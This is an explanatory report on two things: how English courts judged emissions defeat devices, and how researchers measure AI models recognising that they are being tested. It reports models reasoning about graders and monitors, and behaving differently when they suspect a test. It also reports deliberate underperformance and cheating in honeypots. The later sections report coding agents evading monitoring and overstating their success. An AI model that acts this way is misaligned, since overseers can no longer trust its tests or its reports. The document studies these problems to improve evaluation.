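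The claimants alleged about 40 defeat devices but described only around seven as recognising the test, and none of these was the same as Volkswagen's. The others were thermal windows and similar settings, which the claimants objected to because the emission controls worked well in the test and less well outside it.

Both sides took extreme positions. The claimants argued that the controls had to work at any temperature from −15 to 40 °C more or less as they did in the test. On that view, a setting that briefly reduced recirculation by a fraction of a percentage point at −10 °C would be unlawful, and Cockerill thought that nearly every diesel car of the period would then contain a defeat device. Some manufacturers argued that the law bans only true cheating software. Others claimed so much freedom to trade one pollutant against another that, in her view, they could have done almost anything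 as long as the car passed the test.

She defined a defeat device narrowly. It must sense at least one parameter of the test, or the test's boundary, and its purpose must be to make the emission controls work better when it senses a test. It doesn't have to identify the test as precisely as Volkswagen's software did. The definition also covers a "boundary device", whose settings closely follow the limits of the test, but not an ordinary thermal window, which simply responds to cold air.

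The two courts now differ on several points:

| Question | Court of Justice | High Court in England |
|---|---|---|
| Must the device respond to the test? | No | Yes, to the test or its boundary |
| What counts as normal driving? | Includes temperatures below 15 °C | 3 to 30 °C, if the question arises |
| Is protecting the engine enough for exception (a)? | No, safe operation must also require it | Yes, either reason is enough |
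| Can that exception cover a device that operates most of the year? | No | Yes |
| Does it fail if another technical solution was available at approval? | Yes | Not necessarily, but the bar is relatively high |

Brexit made these differences possible. The Court of Justice decided *CLCV* two weeks before EU law stopped applying in the UK, and Cockerill followed its requirement of sudden or exceptional damage. The 2022 rulings came after that cutoff, so English courts may depart from them. Burgess (2026), a lawyer at Addleshaw Goddard, treats this departure as a sign of where product claims in Britain and the EU are heading. The claimants' solicitors, Leigh Day (2026), describe a "significant divergence" between Great Britain and much of Europe.

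### Burden of proof and test data at the trial

The narrow definition decided much of the case, but the claimants would have lost many of their allegations even under the broader definition that Cockerill also considered. Constable (2026) summarises her findings under that broader definition in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and others*, a later judgment on how the litigation should proceed. At Mercedes, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan, 12 of 32 alleged devices would have been unlawful. The devices for which she would have found a loss of effectiveness included thermal windows in two Renault models.

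Many of the rest would have failed for lack of proof. Cockerill put the burden of proving reduced effectiveness on the claimants. If they did so, the manufacturer would have to justify the device under one of the exceptions. If the claimants then argued that a different technology would have made the device unnecessary, they would have to prove that this technology existed and was available.

She also doubted that experts could prove reduced effectiveness by "desktop analysis", which means reading the settings and calculating their likely effect. They would normally need emissions tests as well. But changing the temperature in a test also changes friction, combustion and much else, so it's hard to isolate the effect of one setting. The experts proposed several methods, and Cockerill called the two she preferred the "least worst options".

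For Mercedes' thermal windows, 43 of 47 tests scored below 2 on one of these methods, which gives a car at the emission limit a score of 1. The four higher scores all came from cold tests, which Cockerill considered a poor comparison because of the range she had set for normal driving. Nobody had run a test hot enough to trigger the upper ends of the windows, so she had no evidence that they reduced the effectiveness of the emission controls. Under the US rule, the manufacturer would have had to supply the missing evidence.

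### A device that a judge inferred from its settings

Cockerill found unlawful devices in three of the sample cars, one Mercedes and two from Peugeot-Citroën. The Mercedes device comes closest to recognising a test rather than only responding to temperature.

In that car, a wax thermostat normally lets coolant flow to the radiator once the engine reaches 95 °C. The device lowered this to 70 °C, which kept the engine cooler. According to the claimants, this was meant to stop the software from cutting exhaust recirculation as the engine warmed up. The device worked only if the outside air was between 15 and 35 °C and several other readings were within set limits. It also had a timer, which ran for between 1,300 and 1,600 seconds if the engine started at 20 to 30 °C, longer than the 1,180 seconds of the official test.

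Mercedes pointed out that the device responded in the same way to the same conditions on the road and in the laboratory. It had also switched on during a road test at 16 to 19 °C. Germany's vehicle regulator, the KBA, had nevertheless concluded in 2019 that the device was "not a test bench detection, but a recognition of the test situation". A German court annulled the resulting recall order in November 2025. Cockerill decided the question on the evidence before her.

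She saw "no smoking gun" in the settings and test results alone. Mercedes' expert suggested that 70 °C was a "sweet spot" that kept both NOx and soot low, and she accepted that this might justify some tailoring. But she found no trace of the idea in documents from when engineers designed the device. When the KBA asked for an explanation, Mercedes had talked about protecting the engine instead. According to an internal document on removing the device, the coolant would no longer stay at 70 °C "during the 20°C NEDC", the European test. The device had also rarely come on outside the test.

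The judge concluded that two settings so close to the limits of the test were unlikely to be a coincidence, but added that this was "not a conclusion of intent to cheat the test". The High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), a press summary, describes the requirement as an "intention" to make the emission controls work differently when the car senses a test. The judgment refers to an "intentional and/or impermissible purpose", which she could infer from how the device worked, without an engineer's confession.

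Measurement added surprisingly little to the evidence. To switch the device off for a comparison, the testers had to hold the engine at 3,200 revolutions per minute for five seconds, which produced a burst of NOx. Total emissions were 6.4 percent above the limit, which is within the normal variation between tests. The device also seems to have come back on for about two minutes in the middle of the test. Tests for the KBA had been more suggestive, because a car without the device passed at 23 °C and failed at 28 °C, but that car had a different gearbox and a less powerful engine.

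Cockerill decided, very narrowly, that the evidence did not show a loss of effectiveness. This didn't matter under her definition, because she had already found that the device was there to get the car through the test. The result is still odd, because the claimants proved that the car had a defeat device without proving that the device made it dirtier, while thermal windows that may have had a larger effect remained lawful.

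The Peugeot-Citroën device split the main injection of fuel into two. Cockerill accepted that its primary purpose was to reduce noise and soot. But seven conditions and a timer confined it almost entirely to the fastest part of the official test, and in a road test it ran for one second. Its settings gave the best results in the official test, and she found that it was a defeat device despite its primary purpose. In this case, the test data also showed reduced effectiveness.

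### Access to software and documents

All of this required more than exhaust readings. The experts examined the original and updated software and calibrations of the sample cars. Engineers then "rolled back" cars to earlier versions and tested them in the laboratory and on the road. This gave the court close to a controlled comparison, although the updates could change several settings at once.

Mercedes also disclosed more than 670,000 documents, at a cost of £7 million. According to the company, only 150 of them were included in the trial bundles. Mercedes called no engineers as witnesses, and the claimants asked Cockerill to hold this against the company. She refused for the coolant device, because the two engineers the claimants named did not appear to have designed it. But the lack of documents explaining the settings did count against Mercedes, because it left the inference from those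 settings unrebutted.

Cockerill did not have full confidence in the neutrality of either expert on the Mercedes cars, despite their access to so much material. The claimants' expert was a chemical engineer who had long acted for claimants in diesel cases, and Mercedes' expert had calibrated similar cars for manufacturers. She found Mercedes' expert more impressive, mainly because he knew more about engines.

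Before the trial, Mr Justice Constable allowed the public to see unredacted court papers that listed some of the parameters and values in the emission controls, according to Duane Morris' *English court gives green light for public to access unredacted pleadings*. He saw "no proper justification" for keeping them secret. Outside experts can therefore check at least part of the technical case, which they could not do if manufacturers could treat every threshold as a trade secret.

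The legal position may still change. The claimants have said they intend to appeal, and Mercedes told reporters after the judgment that it was considering an appeal against the finding on its coolant device, according to Dawn's *Carmakers win first round in lawsuits over diesel emissions* (2026). In August 2026 Constable paused the damages trial for the other manufacturers but kept the Mercedes part, which is due to begin on 26 October 2026.

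## Claude Opus 4.6: counting how often a model says it is being tested

On 24 January 2026 Anthropic gave Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception and similar behaviour, early access to an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.6, followed by another version two days later. Apollo was looking for misalignment, which roughly means behaviour that serves goals the developer didn't intend. It declined to count the lack of alarming findings in the model's favour, although testers normally would.

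Anthropic printed Apollo's summary in the model's system card, the technical report that accompanies a release. In preliminary testing Apollo saw no flagrant misalignment, but it reported "high levels of verbalized evaluation awareness", meaning that the model's text often mentioned the possibility of a test. Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would take a long time to develop. It therefore gave no formal assessment and added that its testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6".

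Apollo said only that its tests couldn't show whether the model behaved well because it recognised them as tests. Unlike the regulators who refused to certify Volkswagen's cars, Apollo could only withhold its own opinion.

The same system card contains a result that seems to contradict Apollo's. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested an early snapshot of Opus 4.6 over three working days and found that it mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3 percent of interactions. Apollo's summary gives no figure for "high levels", but presumably they were above 2.3 percent. Both findings could be correct, because the rate depends heavily on which tests the model faces and how the testers count.

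### How testers compute the rate

The verbalization rate is the share of runs in which the model writes that it may be under test. Most of the runs are simulated. Petri, an open-source tool that many of these studies use, has one AI model test another. The testing model reads a scenario description, then plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the tested model tries to use. Anthropic's in-house audit of Opus 4.6 worked similarly. A version of Claude Opus 4.5 without the usual safeguards ran and scored about 2,400 investigations per model.

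How often a model mentions being tested depends partly on how convincing the simulation is. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026) found that unmodified Petri often produced suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results. They built a more realistic version that imitates Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, in use inside the company. On the same research tasks, every model they compared mentioned being tested less often in the realistic version.

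People can't read thousands of long transcripts, so the testers have another AI model scan them for mentions of testing, using a written rubric. At AISI, people then check the transcripts that the scanner flags, which removes false alarms but can't recover mentions that the scanner missed. AISI's rubric is broad and counts any suggestion, even a hypothetical one, that the situation might be a test or an attempt to trick the model into doing harm.

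A stricter rubric can give a far lower rate. In their August 2026 study of six models, Heidari and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 grade 3,000 outputs from each model on a scale from 0 to 3. A faint or ambiguous hint of awareness scored 1, and a clear statement scored 2. Olmo 3 32B, an openly available model, had the highest rate of the six, with 6.1 percent of its outputs scoring at least 1, but only four of its 3,000 outputs (0.13 percent) scored 2 or more.

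The grader's instructions can matter even more than the threshold. Heidari and colleagues graded the same outputs again with GPT-5.4, this time asking only for a number from 0 to 100, with little guidance on what should count. For the versions of Olmo 3 trained further after the basic text-prediction stage, the share of outputs scoring above zero rose from 3–6 percent to 57–67 percent. The two sets of grades barely agreed on which outputs showed awareness, with agreement of at most 0.09 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

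The researchers read 80 of the outputs that scored 0 on the strict rubric and 75 or more on the loose one, and only four explicitly mentioned evaluation. In most of the others, the model was only reasoning about its instructions. One model, playing a supermarket manager, noted that it should blame the shop's closure on the safety of the area rather than on money, and this output scored 0 on the strict rubric and 95 on the loose one. The strict rubric looks clearly better here, although Heidari and colleagues hadn't checked it against human raters either.

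### Counting conversations that branch

Petri's testing model can also rewind a conversation and try something else, often because the tested model has just said that it suspects a test. One run can therefore contain several branches, and the tested model may mention being tested in only some of them. Souly and colleagues therefore report three figures: whether the last branch contains a mention, whether any branch does, and the average share of branches that do.

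Suppose a tester has four runs of an invented model:

| Run | Branch 1 | Branch 2 | Branch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "This is a test" | "This might be a test" | No mention |
| B | "This might be a test" | No mention | |
| C | No mention | | |
| D | "This might be a test" | | |

If "might be" is enough, run A has mentions in two of its three branches, run B in one of two, run C in none and run D in its only branch. The average is (2/3 + 1/2 + 0 + 1) / 4, or 54 percent. The other figures follow in the same way:

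| What counts as a mention | Last branch | Any branch | Average over branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Might be a test" or "is a test" | 25% | 75% | 54% |
| Only "is a test" | 0% | 25% | 8% |

The same seven branches give rates from 0 to 75 percent, all of them correct. The any-branch figure shows whether the model ever voiced a suspicion, but it rises with the number of attempts the tester makes. The last-branch figure mostly measures how well the tester can find a branch where the model doesn't voice one. Souly and colleagues point out that the tester may settle on a branch where the model did voice a suspicion and the tester missed it.

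### Rates for successive models

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, brought the subject to wider attention. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported for Fortune that the model often recognised tests, and quoted what it had told safety researchers: "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." Opus 4.5 followed in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. AISI has published two sets of rates that include these models, one in its case study and one in its summary for the Opus 4.6 system card:

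| Model | Case study, reasoning off | Case study, reasoning on | Opus 4.6 system card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (a pre-release version in the case study) | 12.7% | 17.1% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | | | 2.3% |

The rate falls with each new model in every column, and Anthropic's own tests of Opus 4.6 also showed a drop. But in the case study, the older Claude Opus 4.1 generally mentioned tests less often than either Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, so the rate had not always been falling.

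The size of the drop is also unclear. Opus 4.5 mentioned tests about half as often as Sonnet 4.5 in the case study, but almost as often in the later figures. Sonnet 4.5's own rate fell from 26.5 or 36.3 percent to 11.4 percent between two sets of tests by the same institute. Since the model was the same, most of the difference probably comes from the scenarios, the scanner or the counting rule. AISI doesn't specify any of these in its summary in the system card.

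Comparing models from different developers is harder still. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a rate of zero in the case study, but this is very weak evidence that it doesn't recognise tests. AISI could read the Claude models' chain of thought but not GPT-5's, and GPT-5 writes little else while using tools. Anthropic's system card has a somewhat fairer comparison, in which models from several developers went through the same 362 Petri scenarios and three AI models from different companies scored each transcript. Claude models mentioned tests more often than the others, but this comparison would also be skewed if some developers reveal less of their models' reasoning.

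Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, criticises single rates from AI graders more generally, because researchers usually publish them without the error analysis that readers need. The paper studies how retraining changes a model's behaviour, but its remedies would work here too. One is to test the same model twice and see how far the rate moves when nothing has changed. Another is to treat several versions of one question as a single observation, since their answers tend to be correlated. By the same reasoning, ten branches of one implausible scenario provide much less evidence than ten separate scenarios.

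### Mentions without recognition, and recognition without mentions

A mention of a test can be a passing thought. Souly and colleagues found that models often raised the possibility, carried on with the task, and later reasoned confidently as if the situation were real. A mention can also be a sensible guess prompted by a broken task. During training, Opus 4.6 wrote that an empty database might be a test scenario. When asked to prove a false theorem, it wondered if the problem was meant to test whether it would notice. Neither remark shows that the model could tell a safety evaluation from ordinary work.

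The opposite error, in which a model recognises a test but doesn't mention it, is more worrying for anyone who relies on safety tests. To look for it, AISI showed models pairs of transcripts, one from real use and one from a simulation, and asked which was the evaluation. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Opus 4.6, the model that mentioned tests least often, was right 80 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for Opus 4.5 and 62 percent for Sonnet 4.5.

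When AISI asked about one simulated interaction at a time, Opus 4.6 called it an evaluation in 45.5 percent of cases, compared with 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5 and 15 percent for Sonnet 4.5. This increase is harder to interpret without knowing how often each model also called real interactions evaluations, because a model that gave that answer every time would score 100 percent.

Identifying a test when asked is also different from noticing it during the test. To look for awareness during the test, Anthropic used an "activation oracle", a copy of the model that it had trained to describe in words what activations represent. Anthropic applied the oracle to a test in which the model has an opportunity to blackmail someone. It chose this test partly because the scenario is one of its less realistic ones. It took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses, had the oracle describe the activations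 at each one, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check the descriptions for awareness of an evaluation. A response counted as showing awareness if even one of its 50 descriptions suggested it.

By this measure the model very often recognised the test, including in many responses that never mentioned one. But the rule requires only one hit in 50 tokens, so even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. If the oracle wrongly brought up evaluation for 2 percent of tokens, independently of one another, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 tokens would be 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 percent. The result makes unspoken recognition plausible for this one scenario, but it doesn't give a trustworthy rate. Researchers would need to test the oracle on models for which they already know the right answer.

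### Reading recognition from activations

A linear probe is simpler than an oracle and easier to check. Heidari and colleagues' probe, built from their 16 pairs of real-user (x⁺) and AI-evaluator (x⁻) prompts, is a direction in the model's activations. At each layer, or stage of the model's computation, they recorded the activations a(x) at the last token of every prompt and averaged the differences:

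v = (1/16) Σ [a(x⁺) − a(x⁻)]

The probe scores a new prompt by how strongly the model's activations point in the direction v. A high score suggests real use, and a low score suggests a test.

The researchers then tested the probe on prompts they had not used to build it. They compared 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, with 100 from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and repeated this ten times with fresh samples. They measured success by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen real prompt higher than a randomly chosen test prompt. An AUROC of 0.7 means that the probe orders about 7,000 of the 10,000 possible pairs correctly.

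Every model exceeded 0.7 at its best layer. That is well above chance, but a probe that gets up to three pairs in ten wrong can't reliably classify any single prompt. Other layers did much worse, and several in the Olmo models fell below 0.5.

The probe's scores barely tracked a model's mentions of tests from prompt to prompt, and the two also diverged during training. Heidari and colleagues had four versions of Olmo 3 32B from successive stages of its training. The probe could already separate the two kinds of prompt in the earliest version. It improved when the model learned to imitate example answers and changed little afterwards. The share of outputs with at least a hint of awareness rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percent at the imitation stage, and then to 6.1 percent in the final version that reasons before answering. The later rise may only mean that the model wrote down more of its reasoning,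 not that it recognized tests more often.

The direction is related to what the models write. When the researchers pushed activations towards its test-like side, the average awareness grade rose in three of the four models they tried, by between 0.2 and 1.5 points on the scale from 0 to 3. This does not show whether recognizing a test also changes how a model treats a harmful request.

### Does the probe detect tests or just artificial style?

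MASK prompts are elaborate role-plays and WildChat prompts are whatever users typed, so a probe could separate them by style alone. Devbunova's experiments with rewritten prompts support the same objection to probes in general.

Heidari and colleagues reply that the two prompts in each of their 16 pairs match in style, length and topic, so the direction is unlikely to reflect those features. They also tried random directions, which stayed close to 0.5 at every layer. But they matched only the prompts they used to build the probe. The MASK and WildChat prompts they tested it on still differ in topic, style and length, and a direction that separates "real user" from "AI evaluator" might also respond to prompts that sound contrived. The comparison with random directions shows that this direction separates the prompts unusually well, but not which difference between them it detects.

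One of their results also supports the objection. In Nemotron, the largest model, the usual probe worked only in the earliest layers. When the researchers instead averaged over all the tokens in a prompt, the middle layers also separated the two kinds of prompt, but the wrong way round, with an AUROC of about 0.3. A threshold they had set using maths and trivia-style benchmarks therefore gave backwards answers on MASK. Since all three benchmarks are tests, this is hard to explain if the probe measures a belief about being tested, and easier to explain if it responds to some feature of the text that varies between benchmarks.

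AISI's case study separates style from subject matter more directly, though it relies on asking the models rather than using probes. Souly and colleagues took records of AISI staff using Claude Code for real work, summarised the tasks, and had models carry them out again in the realistic simulation. Even the model that was best at telling these simulated sessions from the real ones was right only 62 percent of the time. The researchers then used the same simulation for scenarios where the models had a chance to sabotage safety research. The models identified those as evaluations much more easily, and often gave the sensitive, high-stakes subject as their reason.

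So an artificial style wasn't the main clue for these models. Souly and colleagues note that a model that recognises tests by their subject matter might also suspect one when a real researcher at Anthropic asked for help with the same sensitive task. It would be wrong, but it would behave the same way in the test and in real use, so the test would still predict its behaviour. A high rate of recognition therefore doesn't by itself make a test useless.

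### Metagaming: reasoning about the grader

A model can also adapt to oversight without considering whether it is in a test. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026) uses "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about how somebody might grade, reward or monitor it when this isn't part of the situation in the prompt. The term comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to decide what your character does. A model can metagame without deciding whether it's in training, in a test or in real use, and it can be wrong about what the grader wants.

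In one of Apollo's tests, for example, the instructions told the model not to use code for intermediate calculations. The model considered using it anyway, but complied after reasoning that somebody could see it had run code. A rubric that covers only the claim "this is a test" would miss this reasoning, which matters because a model that complies for this reason might not do so when it thinks nobody is watching.

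OpenAI studied how such reasoning developed in its reasoning model o3 during a stage of training that rewarded only success at tasks and came before any safety training. The share of runs in which the model said it was in an alignment evaluation rose from 2 to 20.6 percent on alignment tests and stayed at zero on tests of engineering ability. Metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of test. In at least one test, it became steadily more common while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase.

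The model's vocabulary also shifted toward words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be observing or grading it. It used "Redwood", apparently after the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, for almost anything to do with safety or evaluation. OpenAI's researchers needed extensive manual reading to spot these terms. A scanner with a fixed list of words would have missed them, and the rate it reported might have stayed flat while the reasoning became more common.

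Such rates can also differ for reasons other than whether the model recognizes a test. In a test of deliberate underperformance, OpenAI told the model that it was being evaluated and that a score above a certain threshold would block its release. As training progressed, the model reasoned about the evaluation much more often. There was no such increase in a second version, where a score below the threshold would block its release. The model had the same information about being in a test both times, but it wrote about the evaluation more when it had a reason to do badly on purpose.

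Between the end of this training stage and o3's release, metagaming changed differently across tests. In a test where the model could falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent of runs, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. In a coding test with an impossible task, metagaming barely changed, from 62.1 to 58.3 percent. In the underperformance test, it rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent. OpenAI offers two explanations for the steep fall in the first test, but the metagaming rate alone isn't enough to distinguish between them. The model may have learned to behave well for the intended reasons, or it may have learned not to write down its reasoning about graders.

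OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, measures metagaming in a much newer model. OpenAI revised the name and substance of the metagaming section six days later. It also added to the card's discussion of alignment that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. A metagaming rate for Astra can't extend AISI's series for the Claude models, because it also includes reasoning about rewards and monitoring that never mentions a test.

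Developers could try to train this reasoning away, but a model that loses reward whenever its chain of thought mentions a grader may just learn not to mention it. OpenAI is therefore using its models' written metagaming to check other detection methods while it is still legible enough to study.

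## OpenAI's coding models: comparing a safety test with real use

A developer can measure how often a model recognises tests without finding out whether the model behaves differently in them. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema argues that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a later Anthropic model, is an example. In 43 percent of audit transcripts, Anthropic's automated judge connected internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice by the model, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

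To find out whether a model behaves differently under test, researchers have to compare its behaviour there with its behaviour in real use. Two OpenAI researchers published such a comparison for coding models on 3 November 2026.

### Six models and a test about warnings

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studies agents, which are models that work through long tasks on their own using tools such as a file editor. During a task, an agent may come across a warning, restriction or obstacle and have to decide how to respond. For example, an agent asked to free up disk space might find a folder with a note that says not to delete anything inside. A safe agent leaves the folder alone or asks the user before deleting anything in it.

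Hsu and Arnesen gave six models a safety test about respecting warnings and compared the results with anonymised logs from Codex, OpenAI's AI coding tool. Most coding sessions presumably contain no such warning, so comparing the test with all of Codex would mean little. They therefore define the gap as the difference between performance in the test and on real decisions that "test a comparable distinction".

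All six models succeeded less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae, an Argentine news site. Infobae also reports that the models' reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6 to 23.5 percent of cases in real use. As with Claude Opus 4.6, such rates depend on how the researchers score mentions. Even the lowest rate in the test was more than twice the highest rate in real use, so the models could tell the two apart to some extent. But the rates in real use are surprisingly high, since nearly all of those mentions must have been mistaken.

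All six models did worse in the test, but this is weaker evidence than six independent results would be, because the models took the same test and probably had much of their training in common. If the results were independent and each model had been equally likely to do better or worse, the chance of all six doing worse would be 1 in 64. According to Infobae, the researchers caution that six models are a small sample and that they could match test cases with real ones only approximately.

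OpenAI described the result a little more narrowly in a December post on how it measures alignment. It wrote that models with high rates of metagaming (reasoning about graders and oversight) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. It added that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use. The test could therefore still help OpenAI choose between two models, even though it was misleading about how often either would respect a warning.

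### What the models thought the test was for

Hsu and Arnesen argue that models did worse when they suspected a test because many of them guessed its purpose wrong. Infobae reports that models succeeded in 61.3 percent of the runs where they inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8 percent of those where they thought it was about resisting prompt injection. The overall success rate was 46.1 percent.

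In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or file that an agent will read. A secure agent ignores them. But a warning in a file can look a lot like an injected instruction, and an agent that takes it for one has a reason to ignore it and continue its task. An agent that does so would pass a test for resisting prompt injection but fail a test for heeding warnings.

These percentages alone don't show that the guess caused the behaviour, because some of the test's warnings may have been clearer than others, which would make the purpose easier to guess and the warning easier to obey. So Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment that varied what they told the models. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its success. Telling it the correct objective raised success substantially, and telling it an incorrect one lowered it.

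This is good evidence that a model's beliefs about a test's purpose can change its behaviour, but weaker evidence that they explain the whole gap between the test and real use. Telling a model that a test is about respecting warnings comes close to telling it to respect them, so it may have a larger effect than the model's own guess would. A correct guess also may not have been enough to close the gap. If 46.1 percent is the average for the six models, their average success in real use was between 56.3 and 83.5 percent, and the 61.3 percent for correct guesses is near the bottom of that range.

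*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* gives similar evidence for a different model, Qwen3-32B, on the FORTRESS dataset. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it wrote that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it wrote that the user was testing its boundaries. A single rate of "evaluation awareness" would combine these two beliefs even though they predict opposite behaviour.

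### Why the direction matters

Volkswagen's defeat device made its cars perform better in the test than on the road, so regulators approved cars they would otherwise have rejected. A regulator that relied on OpenAI's test would have made the opposite mistake, because the models respected warnings more often in real use than in the test.

Under a rule like the one for vehicles, such a model would not count as having a defeat device, because it did better in normal use than in the test. The difference is also unlikely to be deliberate. Volkswagen had an obvious commercial reason to make its cars look clean in a test, but a developer gains nothing from a model that looks less safe than it is.

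The result is only partly reassuring, though. If the models did badly because they misread the test, a future model that guesses the test's purpose correctly could score much higher without behaving any better in real use. OpenAI would then mistake the higher score for an improvement in safety.

Other experiments have found gaps in the same direction as Volkswagen's, with better behaviour under test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a honeypot, a situation built to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent. peralice had spent only a couple of days on the work and called it "very tentative".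 In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), a researcher at Apollo Research, also describes models whose covert behaviour got worse when researchers reduced their awareness of a test.

An experiment at Anthropic found a gap in the opposite direction, with the model behaving worse under test. Researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of them broken or impossible, which rewarded cheating. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that the resulting model still refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, but the researchers could get it to do such things by saying that they would grade it and making the grader clearly visible. Because test results can look better or worse than real behavior, a regulator can't correct them by a standard amount, or even assume that real behavior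 is worse.

### No equivalent of a road test

The engineers who put gas analysers in Volkswagen's cars didn't need the company's permission, and another laboratory could repeat the measurement. They measured emissions in grams per kilometre, which they could compare directly with a legal limit.

Investigators can't attach an instrument to a deployed language model as they can to a car. The developer holds most of the conversations, which are private and often contain personal or commercial information. An investigator therefore has to persuade the developer to share a sample of its logs, find conversations from another source, or simulate real use. Someone also has to judge whether each conversation contains misbehaviour, usually with the help of another AI model.

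In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions from a public dataset and from the traffic of her own organisation, Transluce. She found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in around 2 percent of sessions, and severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in about 2 percent, though some sessions may have had both. One agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one that it couldn't convert. To measure how far behaviour in real use differs from behaviour under test, somebody would also need to test the same agents in similar situations and grade both sets of results in the same way.

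Even a developer with full access to its logs has to interpret them carefully. OpenAI noted in its December post that monitors can miss misbehaviour, and that when a safeguard blocks a harmful action, nobody sees what the model would have done next. The model may also behave differently for other users than it does in logs of employees' work.

### Simulating deployment

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published in June 2026 by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a method for estimating, before a model is released, how it will behave in real use. The researchers took anonymised ChatGPT conversations between users and an older model, cut each one off after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then labelled the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the use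 of tools. The share of replies with each label was the forecast for real use. After the release, the researchers applied the same grader to real conversations and compared the results with the forecast.

They tried this on several models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations in all. They compared the simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" tests, which consist of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the Challenging Prompts in 7, about as many as guessing would.

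Predicting the actual rate was harder. Most forecasts came within a factor of two to five of the real figure. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. On average, the simulation did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. For behaviours that had changed a lot, its forecast was closer than that assumption in 8 of 11 categories.

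Williams and colleagues publicly registered their forecasts and hypotheses, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. They revised the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before looking at how it had behaved. After seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected errors in the data they had registered for the comparison methods. They disclose this, and they don't treat the simulation's better performance than the Challenging Prompts as a confirmed hypothesis.

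The researchers also checked whether GPT-5.2 could tell simulated conversations from tests. Scheming tests are designed to catch a model covertly pursuing its own goals, and reward-hacking tests to catch one getting a high score in a way the task's author didn't intend.

| Sign of awareness | Real use | Simulation | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, shown the transcript, calls it a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% |
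| The chain of thought says that this is an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| The chain of thought shows metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.87% | 76.03% |

On all three measures, the simulation is far closer to real use than to either kind of test. The percentages in the middle row come from only about 54 real and 21 simulated conversations, out of roughly 300,000 of each, so the difference between them deserves little weight. For the measure in the top row, the model often relied on obvious clues in the tests, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py".

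The figure in the middle row is also far below the 4.6 to 23.5 percent that Infobae reports for the coding models in real use. Williams and colleagues counted mentions across ordinary chats with one model, while Hsu and Arnesen looked at other models at moments when a coding agent had to make a safety decision. A real warning may look suspicious to a model even when nobody is testing it. An investigator therefore has no single rate of awareness in "real use" to serve as a baseline for every test.

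Coding agents are harder to simulate than chats. An agent may run hundreds of commands, each dependent on the state of some computer, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the researchers want to predict. So Williams and colleagues had another AI model make up the commands' results. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees.

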